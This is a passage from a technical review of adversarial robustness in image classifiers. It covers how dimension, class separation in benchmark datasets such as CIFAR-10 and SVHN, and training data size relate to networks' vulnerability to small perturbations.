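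Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, show more generally how knowledge of the support can repair an accurate but fragile classifier. They divide the space at random into cells narrower than the gap, so no cell contains both classes. They give each cell the label that the original classifier most often assigns to real data inside it. A cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of its data, so the ordinary error at most doubles. In correctly labelled cells, attacks can succeed only on inputs near a cell wall. On the 500-dimensional spheres, however, a cell narrower than 0.3 would hold less than 10^−260 of the inner sphere, so no realistic sample would put data in a given cell.

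*Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) instead trains a network to predict an input's distance from each class, then chooses the nearer class. It uses the same radii, 1 and 1.3, but each sphere is only 50-dimensional and lies in a 51-dimensional subspace of the 500-dimensional input space. This lower dimension is closer to estimates for image datasets. It also makes errors on the sphere less of a threat, because the upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, at a 1% error rate, rises from 0.104 to about 0.33. But the data never vary in the other 449 directions, which are like the perpendicular directions in which Melamed and colleagues found networks to be fragile.

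Chetan and Kwatra create training inputs at known distances from the surface on which a class lies. They estimate the surface's local shape from each example's nearest neighbours, then move the example a little along the surface and up to 0.14 away from it, just under half the gap between the classes. They train the network to output the distance from the surface for the example's own class and a fixed large value for the other class. For the 50-dimensional spheres, they use 500,000 points on the surfaces and 6 million off them.

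A standard network and the Distance Learner both made no errors on clean test data. Under attack, the Distance Learner was far more robust than the standard network and performed about as well as adversarially trained networks. Chetan and Kwatra tested it only on artificial data, and the method needs an estimate of the dimension of each class's surface.

Class labels on the spheres do not determine how a network should behave between or away from them. The Distance Learner's extra examples specify this directly, and the spectral features supply almost the exact quantity that defines the classes. Their success shows that fragility is avoidable on this kind of data even in high dimension. But both methods rely on distances that suit spheres especially well, so they do not show that labels alone would have been enough to prevent fragility.

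### The same photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the dimension d of three image datasets by resizing every image to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, d rises from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 kinds of vegetable, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

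The experiments used four image classifiers: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50 and a small network on top of CLIP. Each had a standard version and three defended versions, which used adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. Each of the 192 models was trained at a single resolution.

They measured the size of an attack by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per coordinate, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each model, they found the MSE needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE in millionths for the most robust model at each resolution, with the corresponding ℓ2 length in brackets.

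| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 (2.9) | 100 (2.2) | 73.6 (3.8) | 43.2 (4.6) |
| Food-30 | 315 (2.0) | 149 (2.7) | 86.5 (4.1) | 56.6 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 (0.9) | 37.5 (1.4) | 6.5 (1.1) | 3.3 (1.3) |

As resolution rises from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE falls by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB. At the highest resolution, the typical change to a pixel value in a ResynthDB image is about half a brightness step in an 8-bit file. The attack's total ℓ2 length still grows, because the change covers many more coordinates.

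Whether robustness falls therefore depends on how it is measured. In the earlier example of enlarged MNIST images, ℓ2 distances and the best possible robustness both grew in proportion to image width. If larger photographs behaved the same way, the ℓ2 length of a successful attack would grow 6.25-fold as width increased from 64 to 400 pixels, and the MSE would stay constant. The measured lengths grew only 1.3- to 2.6-fold, so the networks gained much less robustness than the larger distances would allow.

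This loss is avoidable with larger images. As with the MNIST images, a classifier for 256-pixel images could average each 4-by-4 block of pixels and pass the result to the 64-pixel classifier. It would withstand about as large an MSE as the 64-pixel classifier does, allowing for small differences in how the images were shrunk. On VegSeed, that is nine times the MSE that the best 256-pixel network withstood. However, it would lose accuracy on clean images, which was typically lower at low resolution.

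### How little space the image classes occupy

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether image classes are spread out enough for the usual proofs from concentration of measure to apply. For each class, they found the perpendicular directions along which its images vary most, then the next most, and so on. They enclosed the images in a box aligned with these directions and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

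If λ stays constant as d grows, the volume shrinks exponentially, and if λ rises, it shrinks faster still.

| Dataset | Average λ per class, 32 pixels | Average λ per class, 96 pixels | λ for the whole dataset, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For an average seed class at 96 pixels, the box has a volume of about 10^−35,000. This implies a density so high that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing unless the MSE exceeds roughly λ/π, or 0.93. For comparison, turning an all-black image all white gives an MSE of 1. The successful attacks had an MSE thousands of times smaller than 0.93, so the theorem cannot explain them.

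The exact volumes are much less certain than this conclusion. A box has nonzero volume only if there are more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used image sizes of only 32 to 96 pixels and created at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They made 100 altered versions of each VegSeed photograph, so in many directions the box may reflect these alterations more than the variety of real seeds.

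The whole dataset is also confined to a tiny volume, so much of the effect comes from properties that all the images share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. Classes that each occupy a small volume can still lie close together. Pal and colleagues found that confining both classes to small regions of a 100-dimensional sphere made a simple classifier quite robust, but those regions were also far enough apart to allow this.

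Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are another reason for caution about the theory. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that on the unit cube, if each label covers at least a fixed share of the volume, choosing the target adds only a fixed ℓ2 length to the attack, whatever d is. For 15 labels with equal shares, this length is about 0.93. On VegSeed, targeted attacks needed on average 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400, which agrees with the predicted trend. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose from 3.5 to 3.9. The theorem assumes spread-out classes, which these are not, so the agreement on VegSeed is little evidence for the theorem's explanation.

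### Dimension without concentration

The experiments on spheres and photographs both weaken explanations from concentration of measure. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so concentration applies within each class, but a perfect classifier exists and one network learned it. The image classes are too localized for the theorem about the cube to apply, but networks trained on them are still fragile. Attacks became easier as the dimension rose in both cases, at least when measured per coordinate for the photographs.

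The resolution study cannot show why dimension matters. Larger photographs contain fine detail that the smaller versions lack, and a network may rely on it. This is especially likely on ResynthDB, where generators may leave faint traces in their images. The number of photographs stayed the same while d grew 39-fold, so there were fewer examples per dimension. Three of the four classifiers began with weights trained on ImageNet, which may suit some resolutions better than others.

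The most robust models are also harder to compare across resolutions, because the best architecture sometimes changed. Adversarial training used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of a step, training covered changes of total length at most 2, and a change of that length has a 39 times smaller MSE at 400 pixels than at 64. This could explain some of the decline in the table, but not the decline in undefended networks, whose required MSE on Food-30 fell by factors of 6.5 to 28.

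The model based on CLIP helps to exclude changes in the network's own input size as the explanation, because it resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. On Food-30, the MSE needed to fool its undefended version still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

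### From spheres to natural images

A controlled experiment can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. The concentric spheres show that rare errors can lie close to typical inputs even when no input is ambiguous, and that these errors can lie within the support of the data distribution. The experiment cannot show how often the same mechanism operates in photographs.

Gilmer and colleagues tested on MNIST whether the error rate alone could explain how close errors are. Digit images, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers cut the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, leaving 1% of the images beyond it. Images were on average 6.59 away from that region in ℓ2 distance. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so no bound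 that depends only on the error rate could explain why its errors were so close. An adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were at an estimated distance of 5.0, so robustness on MNIST can improve without better accuracy.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Only 0.01% of the images lay beyond a cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, but the average image was just 0.084 from the cut.

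None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gap between classes. Gilmer and colleagues chose the radius of 1.3 arbitrarily and did not study how the gap between the spheres affects a trained network. Resizing photographs to change the dimension also changes the amount of detail and the gap between classes. A more direct test would keep the dimension and the training fixed and widen the gap between the spheres until the attack stopped finding errors.

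## How far apart the classes lie in real datasets

Under the separation argument, a classifier's vulnerability to small changes in real data is due to training only if the real classes lie more than twice the attack radius apart. Researchers have tested this by finding the closest pair of examples with different labels, or by calculating the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a set of examples. Both methods apply to finite datasets, mostly of images, whereas the separation condition covers every input that a distribution can produce.

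### The closest images with different labels

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes of photographs from ImageNet). For every training image, they searched exhaustively for the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the gap of the training set. They also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

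| Dataset | Gap of the training set | Smallest distance from test to training image | Usual attack radius | Half-gap divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 18 |

Every ratio in the last column is above 1, so for each training set there is a classifier that labels all the images in the comparison correctly, even under any attack of the usual size.

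Yang and colleagues summarise the full gap between classes as 3 to 7 times the usual attack radius. This range fits MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36. The half-gap is the better measure, because an adversary can move two images to the point halfway between them. SVHN has little room by this measure, with a half-gap of 12 brightness steps on the 8-bit scale and a usual attack radius of 8. The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is high mostly because its usual attack radius is tiny, little more than one brightness step. At the radius of 0.031 that researchers use for CIFAR-10, its half-gap would be 2.9 times the radius.

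In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), Siedel, Vock and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement on the training and test images together. They found a gap of 0.2118, or 54 brightness steps, which agrees with the earlier figure.

### Duplicates, label errors and ambiguous images

Two of the four datasets fail strict separation before cleaning. The SVHN training set contains the same image twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so the gap between its classes is zero. Yang and colleagues set aside both copies and one very noisy image. The next closest pair in SVHN after the duplicates was also labelled 5 and 1, and the 1 was clearly a mistake. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three images that each appeared twice with conflicting labels, such as cat and dog, and two very noisy images.

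These exclusions removed 3 of 73,257 images from SVHN and 8 of 257,748 from Restricted ImageNet, less than 0.005% of each. The table shows the gaps between classes in the remaining images.

By contrast, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) had argued that most training sets contain nearby examples with opposite labels. It proposed deleting some of them before running a nearest-neighbour classifier, so that the remaining classes lie far enough apart. The two views are compatible, because the number of "nearby" pairs depends on the distance required. Requiring a distance of 0.062, twice the usual attack radius, means removing three images from SVHN, and requiring 0.1 would mean removing more.

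The number of exclusions is a poor estimate of the number of wrong labels, because a mislabelled image reduces the gap only if an image with a different label lies close to it. Yang and colleagues ran a comparison that illustrates this, though it had another purpose. They replaced all the labels with random ones and measured the gaps again.

| Dataset | Gap with real labels | Gap with random labels | Average distance to the nearest different label, real labels | The same average, random labels |
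|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

With ten classes, random labelling makes about 90% of the labels wrong. Even then, the half-gap of CIFAR-10 is 0.0625, twice the usual attack radius, and the half-gap of MNIST is 0.116, still above 0.1. Both datasets would therefore have passed the separation test with random labels, so their measured gaps place almost no limit on how many of their labels are wrong.

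Ambiguous images are even harder to detect this way. An image that could reasonably be a cat or a dog reduces the gap between those classes in the distribution to zero. But a dataset usually gives each image one label, so the ambiguity doesn't show in the data unless the image appears twice with different labels. Some of the CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled in Paleka and Sanyal's experiments were presumably hard to make out, yet Yang and colleagues do not report excluding any images from CIFAR-10.

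Measuring distance in ℓ∞ can also miss near-duplicates. Shifting a photograph by one pixel moves every sharp edge in it, and a pixel beside an edge can change from dark to bright. The shifted copy is then far from the original in ℓ∞. If the two had conflicting labels, they would count as well separated even though they show the same thing.

### What an ℓ∞ distance measures

A single pixel can determine the ℓ∞ distance between two images. Siedel and colleagues note that large distances are expected in CIFAR-10 because each is the largest of 3,072 differences. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) measures the distance between classes in ℓ2 instead, because it finds that ℓ∞ distances between images are nearly always close to 1. The averages for MNIST support this claim. It is less accurate for CIFAR-10, where the nearest image with a different label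 is usually about 0.48 away, but one large difference among thousands can still inflate the distance.

Random noise, for example, can create a wide ℓ∞ gap between two copies of the same photograph. If the photograph is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, each copy has 3,072 colour values. Adding a separate random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every value in each copy would still leave a person seeing the same photograph twice. But some pair of corresponding values will almost certainly receive random numbers near opposite ends of the range, so the copies typically end up about 0.197 apart. If one copy is labelled "cat" and the other "dog", their half-gap is about three times the usual attack radius.

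In CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is on average 0.479 away in ℓ∞ distance, compared with 0.476 when labels are assigned at random, regardless of what the images show. These averages suggest that images of the same class are hardly closer to one another in ℓ∞ than images of different classes. Yang and colleagues conclude from the comparison with random labels that distances between classes are much larger than distances within them. That conclusion fits the closest pairs and the MNIST averages, but not the CIFAR-10 averages.

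*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measures distances within classes as well as between them. It calls a dataset misaligned if some example lies closer to an example of another class than to one of its own class. A dataset can be misaligned and still be separated, since separation does not limit how spread out each class is.

CIFAR-10 images are too spread out for the earlier nearest-neighbour guarantee to cover many of them, even though the training set is separated. The guarantee requires every input to have a training example of its own class closer than the gap, which is 0.212 for CIFAR-10. The random-label average implies that a typical image has no neighbour of any class much closer than about 0.47.

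### Distances in ℓ2 and in other datasets

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured how far apart the classes lie in six datasets, using several norms, after removing duplicates and corrupted examples. The datasets include Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey images of clothing, Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and the German traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes. Human Activity Recognition is the only one without images. Each of its examples has 561 measurements from smartphone sensors and is labelled with one of six activities. All data values lie between 0 and 1.

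| Dataset | Examples | ℓ∞ gap | ℓ2 gap | ℓ2 gap divided by √d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.03 | 0.108 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 0.065 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 5.24 | 0.047 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.016 |
| Human Activity Recognition | 2,947 | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.053 |

The last column converts the ℓ2 gap into a typical difference per coordinate, so that datasets of different dimension can be compared. Tiny ImageNet has the largest ℓ2 gap but also the most coordinates. Its closest pair differs less per coordinate than the closest pair in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or the sensor data.

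The traffic sign classes are by far the closest together. The typical difference between their closest pair in ℓ2 distance is about 4 brightness steps. Their ℓ∞ half-gap is 0.035, barely above the attack radius of 0.031 common for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose attack radii to suit each dataset, noting that a radius of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible for traffic signs.

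However, they place the limit too high. For CIFAR-10, accuracy and robustness begin to conflict at a radius equal to the half-gap, which is 0.135 in their sample. They argue that the conflict begins at about 0.25, where an adversary can turn an image of one class into an image of another.

In ℓ2, the MNIST half-gap is about 1.5. This is only slightly larger than a typical successful attack, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors of an ordinary MNIST network at an average distance of 1.3. In ℓ∞, the half-gap appears to be comfortably larger than typical attacks. Most MNIST images are much farther from other classes than the closest pair are from each other, so the half-gap understates how robust a classifier could be on them.

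How well separated the closest CIFAR-10 pairs look also depends on the norm. In the closest ℓ2 pair, colour values typically differ by 0.065. An adversary who may change each image by 0.031 in ℓ∞ can remove any difference up to 0.062 by changing both, and so could make the images identical in many places, probably most. A robust classifier still exists, because the ℓ∞ gap is large, but it would have to use the colour values that differ more, and these might cover only a small part of the image.

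*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* uses a measure that depends less on a single pair of images. For each class, it finds every image's ℓ2 distance to the other classes and averages the smallest 10% of these distances. Turning MNIST pixels fully black or white increased this average, and blurring the resulting images reduced it slightly. Making CIFAR-10 colours more saturated also increased it. Networks were generally more robust on the versions with larger distances. None of these operations changes what an image shows to a person, so the distance between classes depends partly on how the images were processed.

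### The lowest robust error that any classifier could have

A single mislabelled photograph can determine the gap between two classes, so it is more informative to count how many examples a classifier would have to misclassify under perturbation. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) applied this method to image datasets in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the underlying theorem in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

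The method finds the best version of the pairing bound described earlier. In a dataset with k examples from each of two classes, it considers all pairs of examples from different classes that are at most 2ε apart, and selects as many of these pairs as possible without using any example twice. If it selects m pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/(2k).

The theorem also establishes that some classifier reaches this bound. On a finite dataset, this follows from the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matchings, which guarantees that deleting some set of m examples removes every join. The remaining examples with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so a classifier that labels each input by the nearest remaining example is robust on all but the m deleted examples.

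For example, suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat", and it lies close to 50 correctly labelled dogs. The dataset has 50 conflicting pairs, but accepting an error on the mislabelled photograph resolves them all. With two classes of 2,000 images each, the lowest possible robust error is 1/4,000, or 0.025%.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They also tested MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, with 5,000 images per class. Both groups report similar results for other pairs of classes.

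| Data | Norm | Attack radius | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 7 | ℓ∞ | Nearly every radius below 0.5 | 0 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 3 against 7 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 against 7 | ℓ∞ | Up to 0.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 against 5 | ℓ∞ | Up to 0.157 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 against 5 | ℓ2 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 against 5, with heavy Gaussian noise | ℓ2 | 3 | At least 25% |

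At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn any image into uniform mid-grey, so the best classifier can only guess. At every radius that researchers commonly use, the minimum error is zero. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it is still zero at an ℓ2 radius of 3, well above 1.8, which is half the distance between the closest pair in the sample of Risse and colleagues. That pair may belong to other classes. A few close pairs would also barely change the minimum error, since with 5,000 images per class each pair adds only 0.01%.

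Bhagoji and colleagues note that an ℓ2 attack must be much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST to reduce the best classifier to guessing, and they infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Part of the difference comes from dimension, because CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many coordinates, so changing every coordinate by the same amount moves an image about twice as far in ℓ2.

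### Classes blurred with Gaussian noise

In the last row of the table, Pydi and Jog try to go beyond the finite sample. They doubt that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the true distribution under very strong attacks, even if one exists for the sample. They therefore replace each image with a cloud of normally distributed points around it, as in training on noisy copies of the data. The clouds of the two classes overlap, so every classifier makes some errors. With the heaviest noise, the minimum robust error for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3 rises from 0 to at least 25%.

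The noise here has standard deviation σ equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes. If the centres of two clouds are 2σ apart, the best classifier misclassifies 16% of their points before any attack, as in the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions. Under an attack of radius ε, the classifier's error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − ε/σ. For this error to be 25% at ε = 3, σ must be about 9.

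Colour values run from 0 to 1, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 9 to each would make any photograph unrecognisable. Noise with σ = 0.1 is still visible, but the same calculation for two images 18 apart then gives an error of practically zero. The 25% figure is therefore a limit on how well a classifier could do on extremely noisy copies of CIFAR-10, and it is not evidence that cats and dogs overlap in ordinary photographs.

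### From the sample to the distribution

Adding examples to a dataset can shrink its gap but never widen it. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so a larger dataset is more likely to contain two examples that are close. The CIFAR-10 measurements follow this pattern, although they use different selections of images and classes.

| CIFAR-10 images | Pairs with different labels | ℓ∞ gap | Measured by |
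|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from each of two classes | 4 million | About 0.4 | Bhagoji and colleagues |
| 10,000 from ten classes | About 45 million | 0.27 | Risse and colleagues |
| 50,000 from ten classes | 1.1 billion | 0.212 | Yang and colleagues |
| 60,000 from ten classes | 1.6 billion | 0.212 | Siedel and colleagues |

MNIST's gap is also smaller in the larger set, at 0.88 in 10,000 images and 0.737 in 60,000. For CIFAR-10, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images reduced the gap by about a fifth. If each further fivefold increase had the same effect, then at between 100 million and 350 million images the gap would fall to 0.062, twice the usual attack radius. Two measurements are a poor basis for such a forecast. They suggest that the gap shrinks slowly, but they give no reason to expect it to stop shrinking above zero.

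If a sample contains no close pairs, that limits how common such pairs are likely to be. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.21 of a training image from another class. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new images would lie that close to a training image from another class. Yang and colleagues argue informally that close images must be rare because none turned up in the test sets, though they accept that the supports of the classes may be close together.

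That limit concerns distances to the training images, but an adversary can also use images outside the sample, as with the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. The training images are sparse. A typical CIFAR-10 image is nearly 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so many possible images of other classes could lie closer to it than any image in the dataset.

Both methods can be badly misleading about the distribution a sample comes from. Extending the example of two noisy copies of one photograph, suppose that every "cat" and every "dog" is that photograph with fresh random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The labels mean nothing, so no classifier can do better than chance, even without an attack. But in a sample of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, the closest cat and dog would still be about 0.185 apart. Both methods would show no obstacle to robust classification of this sample at a radius of 0.031,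 since the half-gap would be about 0.09 and the lowest possible robust error would be zero.

The minimum that the matching method computes for a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum for the distribution, because the classifier that does best on the sample may do so partly by chance. A high value would therefore be good evidence that no robust classifier exists, but a value of zero is only weak evidence that one does.

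Yang and colleagues state that if the images in a dataset are representative of the distribution's support, then a classifier exists that is accurate and robust on the whole distribution. Measuring distances within the dataset cannot test whether the images are representative.

### Strict separation or separation with exceptions

Strict separation does not accurately describe these datasets. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet violate it as published. A distribution violates it if even one image could fairly have either of two labels. Even when a sample has a gap between classes, no finite number of examples can establish that the distribution's gap is above zero.

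The separation condition is easier to defend when it allows exceptions. As explained earlier, if the classes are r-separated except for inputs with total probability β, some classifier has robust error at most β at every radius below r. Conversely, if a classifier has robust error β at radius ε, removing the inputs on which it fails leaves classes more than 2ε apart. The smallest possible β therefore equals the lowest possible robust error, except possibly at exactly the limiting radius. The matching method calculates this value for a sample.

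In the training sets that Yang and colleagues measured, β is zero or below 0.005% at the usual attack radii. These datasets are curated, and they warn that focusing on such benchmarks can create a false sense of security. They suspect that some photographs of dogs look like cats but rarely make it into standard datasets. In uncurated data, β is likely to be larger.

Human vision is better evidence about the distribution than pixel distances are. People can barely see a change of 8 brightness steps, which is a radius of 0.031, so they would presumably give nearly all altered CIFAR-10 images the same label as the originals. A person, treated as a classifier, would then have about the same robust error at that radius as ordinary error. The human labels in Paleka and Sanyal's experiments were wrong on about 9% of images, which suggests that β is at most about 9% at that radius. This estimate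 assumes the official CIFAR-10 labels are correct, and careful annotators would probably lower it. Ambiguous images could therefore account for a robust error of several percent, but a network with a much higher error at that radius must be failing for some other reason.

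## How networks trained on separated images behave

The classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are far enough apart that a classifier could label every training image correctly under any attack of the usual size. Ordinary training produces a network that labels most images correctly, but such attacks can make it mislabel any of them. Training methods designed for robustness do much better, but the most robust networks known in 2026 still mislabel about a quarter of test images under attack.

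### Standard and robust training in 2020

Yang and colleagues trained networks with six methods. Standard training minimises the loss on the original images, and adversarial training minimises it on attacked ones. TRADES, usually the most robust of the six, minimises the loss on the original images plus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for how much the network's output can change within the attack radius.

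They tested the networks with a ten-step gradient attack, which can miss errors, so the results are upper limits on robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Half-gap divided by attack radius | Standard training: clean accuracy | Standard training: robust accuracy | Most robust method: clean accuracy | Most robust method: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 99.51% | 86.01% | 99.59% | 98.73% |
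| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 95.85% | 2.66% | 91.83% | 58.12% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 93.47% | 7.89% | 90.75% | 82.28% |

Separation does not predict these results well. CIFAR-10's ratio is more than twice SVHN's and nearly as high as MNIST's, but its robust accuracy is the lowest of the four datasets. Making the networks robust also lowered their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points, although the measured distances do not force a trade-off.

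A robust classifier needs outputs that change slowly near the data, so Yang and colleagues estimated how steep each network was. For each test image x, they searched within the attack radius for the altered image x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f(x) lists the network's outputs and the ℓ1 norm in the numerator adds up their absolute changes. They then averaged over the images. On CIFAR-10 the result was 425.71 for standard training and 13.05 for TRADES with β = 6. Over a distance of 0.031, these slopes allow the outputs to change by a total of about 13 and 0.4 respectively.

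Robustness depends on both the network's steepness and how far the correct output exceeds the others before the attack. A method that penalises the gradient of the loss gave a slope of 28.53 and a robust accuracy of 21%, while TRADES with β = 1 gave a similar slope, 28.01, but a robust accuracy of 44%.

The standard CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 0% even on its training images, so its fragility can't be merely a failure to generalise. The TRADES network with β = 6 had a robust accuracy of 91% on its training images but only 49% on test images, so much of the robustness it learned did not carry over.

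Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. For the same TRADES setting, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. The gap between robust training and test accuracy shrank from 43 points to 26, mostly because training accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. With adversarial training, and with a method that combines losses on original and altered images, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and made the networks steeper. On SVHN, dropout helped all three methods.

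They also gave the training method access to the test images, to check whether an ordinary architecture could be robust on them. The resulting CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. This shows that neither the architecture nor the optimiser prevents a robust fit to the images in the dataset, but it doesn't measure robustness on new images.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

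RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 98 CIFAR-10 entries for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, all published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust entry has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The entries average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy.

It is uncertain which network leads, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks another network with the same architecture first. A figure caption in Bunzel's paper puts the highest robust accuracy at only 64%, but that is probably a mistake, since *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a network from the same leaderboard with 71.07%.

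A robust accuracy of 75.28% means a robust error of about 25%. The human labels discussed earlier suggest that ambiguous images account for at most about 9%. The network mislabels only 6.4% of images before any attack, so barely visible changes make it mislabel roughly another 18%.

### More data and larger networks

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that robust image classifiers exist, since people are both accurate and robust, but that learning one takes far more data than learning an accurate one. They measure robustness with a provable guarantee instead of by testing attacks. Every layer of their networks is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, so changing an image by a distance of ε moves the vector of class scores by at most ε. The difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·ε, so no attack within ε can change the label if the correct score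 exceeds every other by more than √2·ε.

Certified robust accuracy, the share of images with such a lead, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The radius in these experiments is 36/255 (0.141), about a thirteenth of the ℓ2 half-gap that Risse and colleagues measured in a CIFAR-10 sample. Even so, a 1-Lipschitz network trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached only 62% certified accuracy on test images.

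Prach and Lampert tested the effect of dataset size by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 62% to 95% would take about five million images, and probably more, because gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Longer training on the same images helped much less.

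They also added as many as a million artificial images from a generator trained to imitate CIFAR-10. The gains continued but eventually faded for networks of fixed size. Other researchers had reached 78.1% with a million such images and a carefully designed training procedure.

Prach and Lampert suggest a reason for the slow improvement. If a classifier is robust mainly on images that resemble a training example, its robustness depends on how far a test image is from the nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, this distance shrinks as if the images varied in about 28 dimensions, so doubling the data shortens it by only 2.4%. They estimate that it would take 10^31 images to bring the nearest neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

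The worst case in their theorem resembles the grid of Li and colleagues. Inputs are strings of 1s and −1s with arbitrary labels, plus one tiny coordinate that reveals the label but that an attack can erase. With 50,000 examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep any learner's average robust error at 49% or more, even though inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart.

CIFAR-10 shares one feature with this construction. Prach and Lampert ranked perpendicular directions by how much the images vary along them, then trained networks on images that kept only some of those directions.

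| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard network: test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| Last 2,560 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| First 16 and last 2,560 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

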